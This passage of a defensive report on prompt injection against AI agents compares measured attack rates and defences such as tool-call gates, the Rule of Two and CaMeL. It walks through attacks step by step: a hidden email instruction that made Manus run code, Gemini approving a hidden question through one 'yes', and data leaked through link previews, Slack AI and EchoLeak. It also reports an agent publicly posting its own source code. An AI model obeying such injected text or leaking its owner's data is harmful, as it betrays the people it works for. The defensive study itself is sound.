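The improvement is clearest where a developer reports results for an old and a new model on the same test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from July, in which the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the corresponding rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The Claude figures don't cover Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5.

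Claude Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported a result for GPT-5.6 Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic's figure was 20.0% and OpenAI's was 27.0%. The attacks, the settings or the version of the model must have differed.

A fixed collection of attacks also becomes easier to resist as models improve, because the participants wrote those attacks for other models, but an attacker can write new ones. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had one model write attacks, a second score how close each came to working, and the first revise them. When this method had direct access to GPT-5, it succeeded in about 5% of attempts. Attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. An attacker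 who knows which model an agent uses, and can pay for access to it, can therefore prepare much better than one who has to guess.

OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red are more demanding than tests with a fixed set of attacks. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-6 Astra, so the model may resist GPT-Red better than it would resist a person who tries a new kind of attack. OpenAI describes using an attacker it kept out of training for its jailbreak tests, but it mentions no such attacker for prompt injection.

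The tests of dots come closest to the shop's situation, because dots work continuously and follow up by text message, email and Slack. In one test, OpenAI gave each of 100 agents an inbox of 500 emails, of which GPT-Red had written 166. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another, GPT-Red refined a single email over many attempts, seeing the agent's response each time. None of the 100 series of attempts succeeded. These results are strong evidence that the agents resist ordinary attacks, although zero successes in 100 series is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 3% per series.

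OpenAI also had people attack dots, often by posing as colleagues, services or other agents. These testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, but it acknowledges some known weaknesses remain. Exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the owner or advanced techniques across several services.

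Results for a complete product don't necessarily carry over to the model inside it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded without added safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, but that result is for Anthropic's own software. A business that runs the same model in OpenClaw may not get the same protection. The agent maker should find out which safeguards come with the model and which it has to build.

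### A warning that came too late

A filter can recognise an attack and still fail if the agent acts first. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that they had connected to a Gmail account:

1. The researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus recognised it as malicious and told the owner.
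2. They noticed that Manus had begun to follow the instruction and stopped only because a safety mechanism considered the action dangerous. They concluded that an instruction the mechanism did not recognise might get through.
3. They tried several ways of disguising the instruction. One that worked was an unusual way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters.
4. Manus tried to decode the text to see what it contained. In doing so, it ran the text as code on the server where the agent worked.
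5. Manus then warned the owner about the email.

The code was a harmless test, and the researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security problems. The attack no longer works. An attacker could have used the same flaw to cause harm, and the owner would have received an accurate warning only after the attack had happened.

A better classifier might have recognised the disguise, but a more reliable fix is to finish screening an email before any tool touches its contents. The software should never run unknown text to find out what it means. If it has to run code, it can do so in an isolated environment without access to the owner's accounts. A late warning is still useful if it lists what the agent has already done, because the owner can then disconnect the agent and look for damage, but "Suspicious email detected" alone would suggest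 that the danger had passed.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a timely warning may not help if the owner has learned to ignore warnings. In a hypothetical example, an agent receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so the owner gets 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones.

| | Hostile messages | Harmless messages | Total |
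|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 999) = 95 / 1,094 = 8.7%

About eleven out of twelve alarms are false, even though the filter judges 99% of harmless messages correctly. Harmless messages outnumber hostile ones by almost a thousand to one, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more false alarms than there are attacks. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless messages.

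If the shop receives 200 messages a day, the owner will see about two alarms a day, with a real one roughly every five days. Most alarms will be customers asking for an invoice. After a few weeks she will probably dismiss alarms without reading them, including the real ones. Five attacks will also get through without triggering an alarm.

The 95% figure would also fall if attackers adapted. Anyone can download some classifiers, test messages on them, and send only the messages that pass. False alarms would continue at the same rate because customers would keep writing as before.

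It is also unclear what the owner should do in response to an alarm. VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison doesn't think it's fair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. The shop owner can't be expected to judge whether a paragraph in an email would manipulate a language model, though she can judge whether she wants to send her customer list to a particular address.

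Agent software should therefore handle most alarms itself. When the filter flags a message, the software can let the agent read it without access to risky tools, and interrupt the owner only if the agent then tries to use one. If that happened with 2% of the wrongly flagged messages, the owner would see about 20 false alarms instead of 999, each about a specific action. A customer asking about opening hours would still get an answer, even if the filter had wrongly flagged the message.

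### What each party can do

The agent maker should give text the correct message role, mark all outside content, and screen every route by which text reaches the agent, including files and tool results. It should also use real shop conversations, with the owners' consent, to measure how many ordinary messages its filter flags, because the catch rate alone shows little about how the filter performs in daily use. When choosing a model, it should look for tests in which attackers could adapt to that model, and repeat some of them in its own software.

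Platform operators can see patterns that a single agent can't, such as a new account sending nearly the same message to thousands of shops. They can slow down or block such accounts and pass a warning to connected agent software. On services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, the operator can't read the messages, but it can still use information such as an account's age and how many strangers the account contacts.

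The owner's most useful decision is probably her choice of model. Attacks in the competition succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, and OpenClaw lets her switch models. She shouldn't save money by giving her inbox to a small model that nobody has tested against injection. If her software has a message filter, she should keep it on, but an advertised catch rate of 95%, or even 99%, isn't a good enough reason to connect the shop's bank account.

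## Limiting what the agent may do, and when it must ask

A good model with a good filter might stop 99 of every 100 hostile messages. The damage from the remaining one depends on what the agent can do, so the shop owner should set its permissions on the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed. Her agent needs a valid login for the shop's mailbox to read an invoice, but the same login would let it forward every email she has. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

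### Giving the agent fewer rights

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights its job requires. The easiest way to apply it is to remove tools the agent doesn't need. The shop's agent looks up orders, answers customers and reads supplier mail, so it doesn't need permission to install software or a shell, which runs commands on the computer. Without them it can't switch off a firewall, even if a message causes the model to try.

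The owner can also assign reading and sending to separate agents. One reads the supplier emails and has no tool that sends anything, while the other answers customers and can't open the mailbox. A hostile email then reaches only the agent that can't send. The two agents still have to exchange information, and a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instruction from one to the other. It is safer to pass only a few fixed fields, such as an order number and a delivery date, and have the software check their format.

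Separate accounts limit the damage further. If the agent has its own mailbox for orders and supplier mail, the owner's bank letters and login codes never reach it. If it has to buy supplies, a prepaid card limits the loss to its balance.

OpenClaw documents ready-made profiles for this purpose. One allows only reading. Another, which suits the shop better, blocks access to files and the shell but still lets the agent send messages. An owner with several agents can give each its own profile. She should also change the default that lets an agent send messages across conversations and services, and limit it to the service or conversation it is working in.

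Platform operators could help by offering narrower permissions. A messaging service might let a business connect an agent that can reply in chats customers have started but can't open new chats or export the contact list. These limits would hold even if an attacker took over the agent software, because the operator's servers would enforce them.

### Rules for each tool call

Some tools have both safe and dangerous uses. The agent has to send messages, and removing that tool would end the service. The gate introduced in the first section handles such cases by allowing, reviewing or blocking each call. To decide well, it needs to know the action, the recipient and where the data came from:

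| Action | Recipient | Source of the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | None | Verified number of the customer who is writing | Allow |
| Reply on WhatsApp | Same chat | That customer's order or public shop information | Allow |
| Send an email | Supplier whom the owner named in her request | The owner's request | Allow |
| Send an email | Address that the agent found in a message | Any | Review |
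| Refund an order | Card that the customer paid with | Order record | Review |
| Send customer records | Anyone outside the shop | Customer list | Block |
| Change a security setting | None | Any | Block |

Emails appear twice with different decisions. A rule based only on the tool's name would have to allow both or interrupt the owner for both.

The agent maker also has to decide what happens to a call that no rule mentions. If the gate allows it, an attacker only has to find a harmful action that nobody listed. If the gate stops it, the owner will sometimes have to approve a harmless action. Stopping it is better for an agent with a narrow job, and the owner can add a rule to allow any harmless call she keeps approving.

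### LivePI's defence trial

Zhao and colleagues added two layers of defence to OpenClaw and repeated their LivePI attacks. The first layer was a text filter that used fixed patterns, rather than a trained classifier, to search for six kinds of suspicious content, including commands to ignore earlier instructions, claims of higher authority and hidden text.

The second layer was a gate that checked every tool call before it ran. The gate received the tool's name and arguments, the filter's findings, the estimated cost and a record of whether the agent had already touched sensitive data in the session. Each rule could return allow, review or block, and the gate applied the strictest result. For example, after the agent had read a secret, any call that could move data elsewhere required a person's approval. After too many blocked calls in one session, the gate blocked all further calls.

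Besides the built-in rules, Zhao and colleagues wrote seven for this installation, covering cryptocurrency wallet material, firewall settings, email access, sensitive documents, passwords and keys, sharing with outside destinations, and system configuration.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. To see how often the defence disrupted ordinary work, the team ran 123 harmless tasks from PinchBench, a collection of tests for OpenClaw. Of 899 tool calls, the gate sent eight to review and blocked one:

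(8 + 1) / 899 = 1.0%

The trial shows that a few rules can stop known attacks with little interruption. It is much weaker evidence about other attacks, because Zhao and colleagues knew the five goals when they wrote the rules. The rules on wallet material, firewall settings and email access each closely match one of those goals. None of the seven rules would cover an attack that made the shop's agent cancel orders or tell every customer that the shop has closed. Zhao and colleagues say they tailored the defence to LivePI and do not claim that it protects against attacks in general.

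The trial also tested the defence less than the number of attacks suggests. Without the defence, 123 of the 169 attacks failed against this model, so the defence mainly had to stop the other 46. Zero successes in 46 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%, even for attacks of the same kind. Nobody ran the defence with the other four models, or tested the filter and the gate separately to see which of them stopped the attacks.

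The 1% interruption rate may not hold for the shop either. The custom rules did not cover many of the tools used in PinchBench, and Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources. The email rule requires review when an agent reads, searches or sends email, especially when outside recipients are involved, so an agent that emails suppliers all day could trigger it constantly.

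A more convincing trial would have one team write the rules and another choose the attacker's goals afterwards, with full knowledge of those rules. Until an agent maker has run such a test, it should say that a 0% result applies only to the attacks it tested.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A rule about the agent's overall design can cover goals that nobody listed. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties:

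- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, meaning a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third capability because it includes changing things as well as communicating. The rule therefore also covers an attacker who wants to move money or delete files.

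Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to steal a user's emails. The developer can stop the attack by removing A, letting the assistant read only emails from trusted senders; B, running it without real private data; or C, having a person check each draft addressed to anyone outside a trusted list.

An agent may also change its configuration during a session. It could search the web with no access to private data, then switch off communication and open the owner's files. Communication must then stay off for the rest of the session, because the agent's context might contain both a hostile instruction and private data. To restore communication, the owner would have to start a new session with an empty context.

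The shop's agent has all three properties, and the owner can't remove A because customers are strangers. She could restrict C by approving every reply, but she would still be doing most of the work herself. She has more room to restrict B. If the software gives each customer a separate session that can reach only that customer's orders, a customer who takes control of the model gains little beyond what they could have got through an ordinary request.

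The rule's usefulness depends on how people classify an agent. Suppose an agent reads public comments and writes posts on the shop's social media account. The owner might think it has only A and C because it has no private data, but an attacker could make it advertise a fake sale to all the shop's followers. The owner should count the account itself as a sensitive system, which gives the agent all three properties. Trusted senders are another weak point, because their accounts can be stolen and they can unknowingly forward hostile text.

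Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is a good way to find dangerous combinations before building an agent, but Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no test results or measurement of how many attacks the rule prevents.

### One request through CaMeL

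CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent handle hostile text and private data in the same task. It follows a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model for planning and another for reading outside text. The planning model never sees that text, and the reading model, called the quarantined model, has no tools.

Suppose the shop owner writes: "Find the latest invoice from Hansen Paper and email the total to Anna, my accountant." An attacker has hidden an instruction in that invoice to send out the customer list. Under the design that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the request would go through these steps:

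1. The planning model receives the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program before anything opens the mailbox:

```
email   = search_mail(sender="Hansen Paper", newest=True)
total   = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", email)
address = find_contact("Anna")
send_email(to=address, text=total)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email under the name "email" and records where it came from. The planning model doesn't see the contents.
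3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the total. Even if it follows the hidden instruction, it can only return a wrong answer, because it has no tool for sending anything.
4. The interpreter finds Anna's address in the contacts and records that source too.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the call against the security policies. It knows that the address came from the owner's contacts and the total from an outside email. A policy can allow this combination and stop one in which private data goes to someone with no right to read it.
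6. The interpreter sends the email to Anna.

An ordinary agent would read the invoice in the same context where it chooses its next action. Here, the attacker can't add a second email because the program has only one line that sends anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data can influence which existing branch runs but can't create new branches.

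The attacker can still affect the data. The invoice could lead the quarantined model to return €9,000 instead of €900, and Anna would receive the wrong total from the owner's real address. If the owner had asked the agent to reply to the address printed in the invoice, the attacker would also control the recipient. CaMeL therefore tracks the source of each value, so a policy could require the owner's approval whenever a recipient's address comes from an email.

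### What CaMeL costs

The planning model has to commit to a plan before it knows what the data contains, which makes some tasks impossible. If the owner asks the agent to "do whatever Hansen Paper needs", the planner can't write the program, because the necessary steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works, notes that some other defences also prevent an agent from completing tasks that depend on what it reads.

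Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a main agent delegates industrial maintenance questions to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred because an extra step became necessary only after the agent had seen a result.

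Small models lose more from these defences. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences with 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. The tests used AgentDojo's tasks and the attack in which the attacker poses as the user. The table shows four of the configurations.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
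|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but the models completed less than half as many tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. With one model, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of cases.

Progent has the agent's own model write the list of permitted calls, and at least one attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Xu and colleagues conclude that a small model shouldn't write the rules that restrict it. An owner who asks her agent to draft its own permissions takes the same risk and should at least check the draft herself.

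CapLite limits an agent's actions with fixed rules. Before reading any outside text, the model lists everything it intends to send, pay or change. Software then allows each action only if the recipient, amount or other decisive value appears in the owner's request. If such a value appears only in an email, the software asks the owner. A rule of this kind would have stopped Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, which replaced the recipient's number with the attacker's.

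CapLite's score of zero follows largely from its design, because the attacks in the table needed an action that the user hadn't requested. The design doesn't restrict what the agent writes in a message, so an attacker could still get a false statement into an email to the right person. Xu and colleagues didn't answer the software's questions to the user and counted those tasks as failures. They make up 8 to 12% of its failed harmless tasks, and some could have succeeded if a real owner had answered.

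Tests with a fixed set of attacks may show almost no benefit from CaMeL when the model is strong. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. CaMeL could have prevented few of these attacks, and it stops an agent from completing many tasks. However, attackers can write new attacks, and CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising them. This protection matters more for an agent that pays invoices than for one that answers questions about opening hours.

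### Where later work found gaps

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had put an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent inserted the summary into its request to the sending agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The sending agent then also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

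Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents separate parts for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction part. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the repair reduced the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 points. The shop owner would need a similar separation if she had one agent for reading and another for sending.

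Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to fit into the design, because their planner would normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. These plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

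Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated a remaining weakness, which they call branch steering. A plan may sensibly include closing any cookie notice that covers a page. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the model that looks at the screen reports it as real. The agent then follows its plan exactly, clicks the notice and lands on the attacker's website. Policies that check recipients don't help much here, because a click has no recipient and its effect depends on what is on the screen.

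Garby and colleagues criticize CaMeL because its interpreter can label a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it, a problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues also discuss. For example, a program might set the delivery method to "express" only if a supplier's email contains a certain word. The word "express" comes from the trusted program, but the supplier controls whether the program uses it. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

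Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, also worked on both of these later studies. Xu and colleagues had no such connection but were promoting a competing design. The three groups still agree that separating plans from outside text stops most injected actions but leaves many useful tasks unfinished.

### One "yes" to two questions

Many of these designs send difficult cases to the owner, which protects her only if she understands what she is approving. The Gemini notification attack mentioned in the section on routes shows how confirmation can fail even when the owner listens carefully.

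Google had already made an earlier version of the attack harder. In that version, a hidden instruction told Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then use a tool. When the researchers tried this again, Gemini refused every time. They noticed, however, that Gemini did act if it had first asked the user about the action and the user had said yes. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how they used this:

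1. The attacker sends the victim a message on WhatsApp, Slack or another app, and the phone shows a notification.
2. The victim, perhaps while driving, asks Gemini to read out the notifications. The attacker's instruction enters Gemini's context.
3. Following the instruction, Gemini produces two questions. One asks whether to open the windows of the victim's home. It is in a language the victim doesn't understand, or in the text of a link, which Gemini's voice doesn't read out. The other, in English, asks whether that was all the victim needed.
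4. The victim answers yes to the English question.
5. Gemini takes the answer as approval of the hidden question and opens the windows.

SafeBreach inferred from trial and error that Google's check compared the user's last answer with Gemini's last output. If so, the check worked as designed, because the output contained a question about the windows and the user had said yes. The mistake was to treat the model's output as a record of what the user had heard and understood.

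The same method got Gemini to save a false name for the victim in its long-term memory and to schedule a task that would read the victim's recent messages every evening. The researchers had failed to do either in their earlier work, but the confirmation let them bypass Google's stricter protection for lasting changes.

The researchers reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that researchers found no evidence of anyone using it in a real attack. SafeBreach published demonstrations of the attack but not how often it succeeded.

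A classifier doesn't ensure that a "yes" refers to the right action, and a new wording that gets past it could create the same confusion. Agent makers should therefore also change how the software asks for approval.

### What a confirmation must show

Just as an agent can't tell a forged approval from a genuine one that looks the same, an owner can't judge a request by details she doesn't see. Let D(u) be what she sees when the agent wants to make the tool call u. If a harmless call u₁ and a harmful call u₂ produce the same display,

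D(u₁) = D(u₂),

she can't approve one and refuse the other, however careful she is. The display must therefore differ whenever a difference between two calls would matter to her. This leads to four things it has to show:

| Detail | What could go wrong without it | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | She approves a draft, and the agent sends it | "Send an email now" |
| Recipient | The email goes to a stranger with a familiar name | The full address, with a note that the shop has never written to it |
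| Data | A short greeting has the customer list attached | The full text and "customers.csv, 1,240 names and addresses" |
| Origin of the request | She assumes that she asked for it herself | "You asked for a summary of today's mail. The agent then read an email from an unknown sender." |

The tool call contains the first three details but not the fourth, because an email that the owner requested and one that a stranger requested can be otherwise identical. Software usually can't determine which sentence led the model to make a call, but it can show the owner's last request and list the outside content the agent has read since. In a system like CaMeL, it can also show where each value came from.

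The agent maker should generate the confirmation window directly from the tool call, without letting the model write or summarise any of it. The window should put outside text in a clearly marked box, show the recipient in full, and make long runs of spaces visible. Such spaces hid the stolen WhatsApp messages in Cursor's confirmation window.

Each approval should cover one tool call with exactly the details shown, and the software should refuse the call if any of them change afterwards. The owner should approve by pressing a button on a screen that the model can't write to, and a "yes" in the conversation shouldn't count. A voice assistant can read out a fixed sentence filled in with details from the tool call, then wait for an answer to that sentence alone. For payments and lasting changes, it should send the question to the owner's phone, even if she is driving and has to park before she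 can answer.

A messaging platform could display approval requests from connected agents in a separate area, show the real recipient's account ID in each one, and prevent ordinary messages from looking like these requests.

### When the agent asks too often

An owner who receives many requests may start approving them without reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, call this prompt fatigue. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* treats how far people are willing and able to step in as an open question.

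In LivePI's defence trial, Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the gate sent it to a person for review, so the result depends on how often that person would approve an attack. If the gate had sent the owner all 46 of the attacks that succeeded without the defence, and the owner had approved one in ten out of habit, about five would have succeeded, for an attack success rate of 2.7% instead of zero. A gate that blocks a call outright doesn't depend on the owner's judgement.

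Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk. After a basic check, the agent may read public or internal data that the owner has marked as open. It asks for a quick confirmation before changing the owner's files if any details of the change come from an untrusted source. Sending email, moving money and other irreversible or externally visible actions require strong approval, with more than one proof of identity.

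These levels would reduce the number of questions in an office where the agent rarely writes to outsiders, but they wouldn't suit the shop, whose agent may send 200 replies a day. For the shop, replying to a customer about their own order belongs in the lowest level. The owner would never approve an email containing the customer list, so she should have the software block such actions without asking her.

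Limits can replace many of the remaining requests for the owner's approval. The owner might let the agent issue up to five refunds a day without asking, each for at most €20 and only to the card the customer paid with. Without the daily limit, an attacker could split a large theft into many small refunds. The software can also hold emails to suppliers for ten minutes, so that the owner can cancel one without having to approve them all.

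An attacker may also try to wear the owner down by making the agent ask repeatedly. After she refuses a request, the software should block further attempts at the same action for the rest of the session and tell her what the agent had been reading.

The agent's maker can test whether owners still read the agent's questions. With an owner's consent, it could occasionally show her a request she ought to refuse, such as sending the customer list to an invented address, and ensure that approving it does nothing. If she approves it, she needs fewer questions or a clearer display, and the agent shouldn't be able to make payments until she has one of them.

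## Keeping private data from leaving through links and replies

A rule that checks recipients can stop the shop's agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger. But the agent can also leak the list in a message to the owner herself, if the message links to the stranger's website and the link's address contains the list. The owner therefore has to consider everyone a message can send data to, including whoever runs the websites it links to.

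### The ways out

| Way out | Who gets the data | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the same chat | The person who wrote to the agent | The agent answers |
| Message to a third party | Anyone the attacker names | The agent uses its email or messaging tool |
| Link in a message | Whoever runs the linked website | Someone clicks the link |
| Image or link preview | Whoever runs the website | An app fetches the address in order to display something |
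| Web page the agent opens | Whoever runs the website | The agent fetches the address itself |
| Public post | Everyone | The agent posts |

Links can carry data because an address can contain more than the name of a site. If someone searches a shop's website for paper, the browser may request an address that ends in "?q=paper", and the shop's server usually logs the whole address. An attacker can get an agent to put a customer's phone number in the same position in a link to the attacker's own server. When the link is opened, the attacker can read the number in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist.

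An agent can leak data in a public post even when no attacker has asked for it. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, someone asked one agent to compare notes with another agent, Flux, on Discord. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and publicly posted its source code to compare the two.

### A leak without a click

Messaging apps fetch links automatically to show a link preview, the title and image that appear below a link. This was fairly safe when people wrote the links, because they rarely put secrets in an address. It is riskier when an agent writes them. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, published by a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, describes how an attacker can use previews. For the shop, the attack could work like this:

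1. A stranger sends the shop an email with a hidden instruction to include a certain link in any summary and to add recent customers' names and addresses to the end of the link.
2. The owner asks her agent on Telegram to summarise the new mail. The model reads the email and writes a summary that includes the link.
3. The agent software sends the summary to the owner. The gate has no reason to object, because she asked for a summary and is its only recipient.
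4. Telegram finds a link in the message and fetches the address to make a preview.
5. The stranger's server records the address, with the customers' details in it.

The owner hasn't clicked anything and may not have looked at the message. Deleting the message doesn't help, because Telegram already sent out the details when it made the preview.

### What PromptArmor found

In February 2026, PromptArmor set up a public website that recorded every preview request and the data in the requested address. Visitors could test their own agents, find the resulting request in the log and report which agent caused it. They could also report agents whose links did not produce a preview.

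PromptArmor published the results as charts. Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, an unsigned article, lists these combinations:

| App | Agents whose links the app fetched | Agents whose links it did not fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | |
| Slack | Cursor Slackbot | Claude app |
| Discord | OpenClaw, BoltBot | |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | |
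| Snapchat | SnapAI | |
| WhatsApp | | OpenClaw |
| Signal | | OpenClaw, running in Docker |

Apostol, in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, also names Teams with Copilot Studio and Slack with certain bots as leaking.

Slack fetched links from one agent but not from another, which suggests that the agent maker's settings matter. OpenClaw's links triggered previews on Telegram and Discord but not on WhatsApp or Signal, so the app matters too. An owner therefore can't tell whether an agent or an app is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

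The results came from volunteers, and nobody controlled which versions or settings they used. One recorded request shows that a combination can leak, but a report that nothing happened is weaker evidence because the test may have failed. Intelligibberish writes that Teams with Copilot Studio accounted for the largest share of fetched links, but that doesn't necessarily mean it's the riskiest combination, since more visitors may have tested it. The website recorded only preview requests, so the results don't show how easily a stranger could have got each agent to write the link.

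PromptArmor doesn't report any vendor changing its defaults in response. It published a setting that turns off previews for OpenClaw on Telegram, and with previews off, the test website received no more data. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram*, previews were still on by default in August 2026.

### Turning previews off

The agent maker can often solve the problem with a setting on each outgoing message. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* quotes Slack's documentation, which says that Slack by default "unfurls" (fetches and previews) all links posted by people and by apps. An app can prevent this by setting two options, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false when it posts a message. Willison (2024) passed on this advice under the same title a year and a half before PromptArmor's tests. The code that sends the messages should set both options every time, because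 an attacker could get the model to turn previews back on if the model controlled them.

Messaging platform operators could protect agent owners even when an agent's developer doesn't know about the problem. Operators usually know which accounts are bots, so they could turn off link previews for those accounts by default and let developers of harmless bots, such as news bots, turn them back on. PromptArmor asks for preview settings for each chat or channel, which would let a company keep previews everywhere except where an agent posts.

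The shop owner can turn off link previews for OpenClaw on Telegram by setting `channels.telegram.linkPreview` to false. She should then test this, because a setting can fail or apply only to some kinds of message. She can ask the agent to send her a link to the shop's own website with an invented word at the end, then look for that word in the website's log without opening the link. If the word appears there, something fetched the link. She should repeat the test in every app she connects, including WhatsApp, where the evidence that OpenClaw is safe comes from volunteers' reports.

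Even with previews off, the data still leaves if she clicks the link. It can also leave if she copies the agent's summary into a staff chat on Slack, because the message now comes from a person and Slack may preview the link.

### Slack AI in 2024

Two earlier leaks show why vendors have found it hard to close this route. One involved Slack AI, a feature that answers questions about a company's Slack messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on an API key, a password that programs use:

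1. An employee saves the key in a private channel that nobody else can read.
2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel and posts an instruction there. Nobody else has to join the channel.
3. The employee asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches everything the employee is allowed to read, including all public channels, and puts both messages into the model's context.
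4. The model follows the attacker's instruction. It answers with an error message and a link to log in again, and the link's address contains the key.
5. The employee clicks the link, and the attacker's server receives the key.

The attacker never had access to the private channel and didn't need to know what was in it. The answer cited only the employee's own message, so the employee had little chance of finding out where the link came from.

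PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that every member of a workspace was meant to be able to search public channels. The point about search was correct but didn't address the report. The employee was allowed to read both messages, so checking read permissions would have found nothing wrong. Slack needed to check what data the answer sent out after the model had combined the messages.

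PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August. Slack (2024) announced the next day that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It didn't explain what the patch changed.

### EchoLeak in 2025

The Slack AI attack needed a click. Researchers at the company Aim Security removed that step in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. As Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025), the attacker only had to send an employee one email and wait for the employee to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve that email. Four of Microsoft's defences stood in the way, and each failed for a different reason:

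| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for prompt injection | The email's instructions read like an ordinary request to the employee |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed one of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used |
| The need for a click | The link was the source of an image, which the app loaded by itself |
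| An allowlist of sites from which the app could load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address passed to it |

The app therefore requested an image from Microsoft's own service, which forwarded the request, with the stolen data in the address, to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

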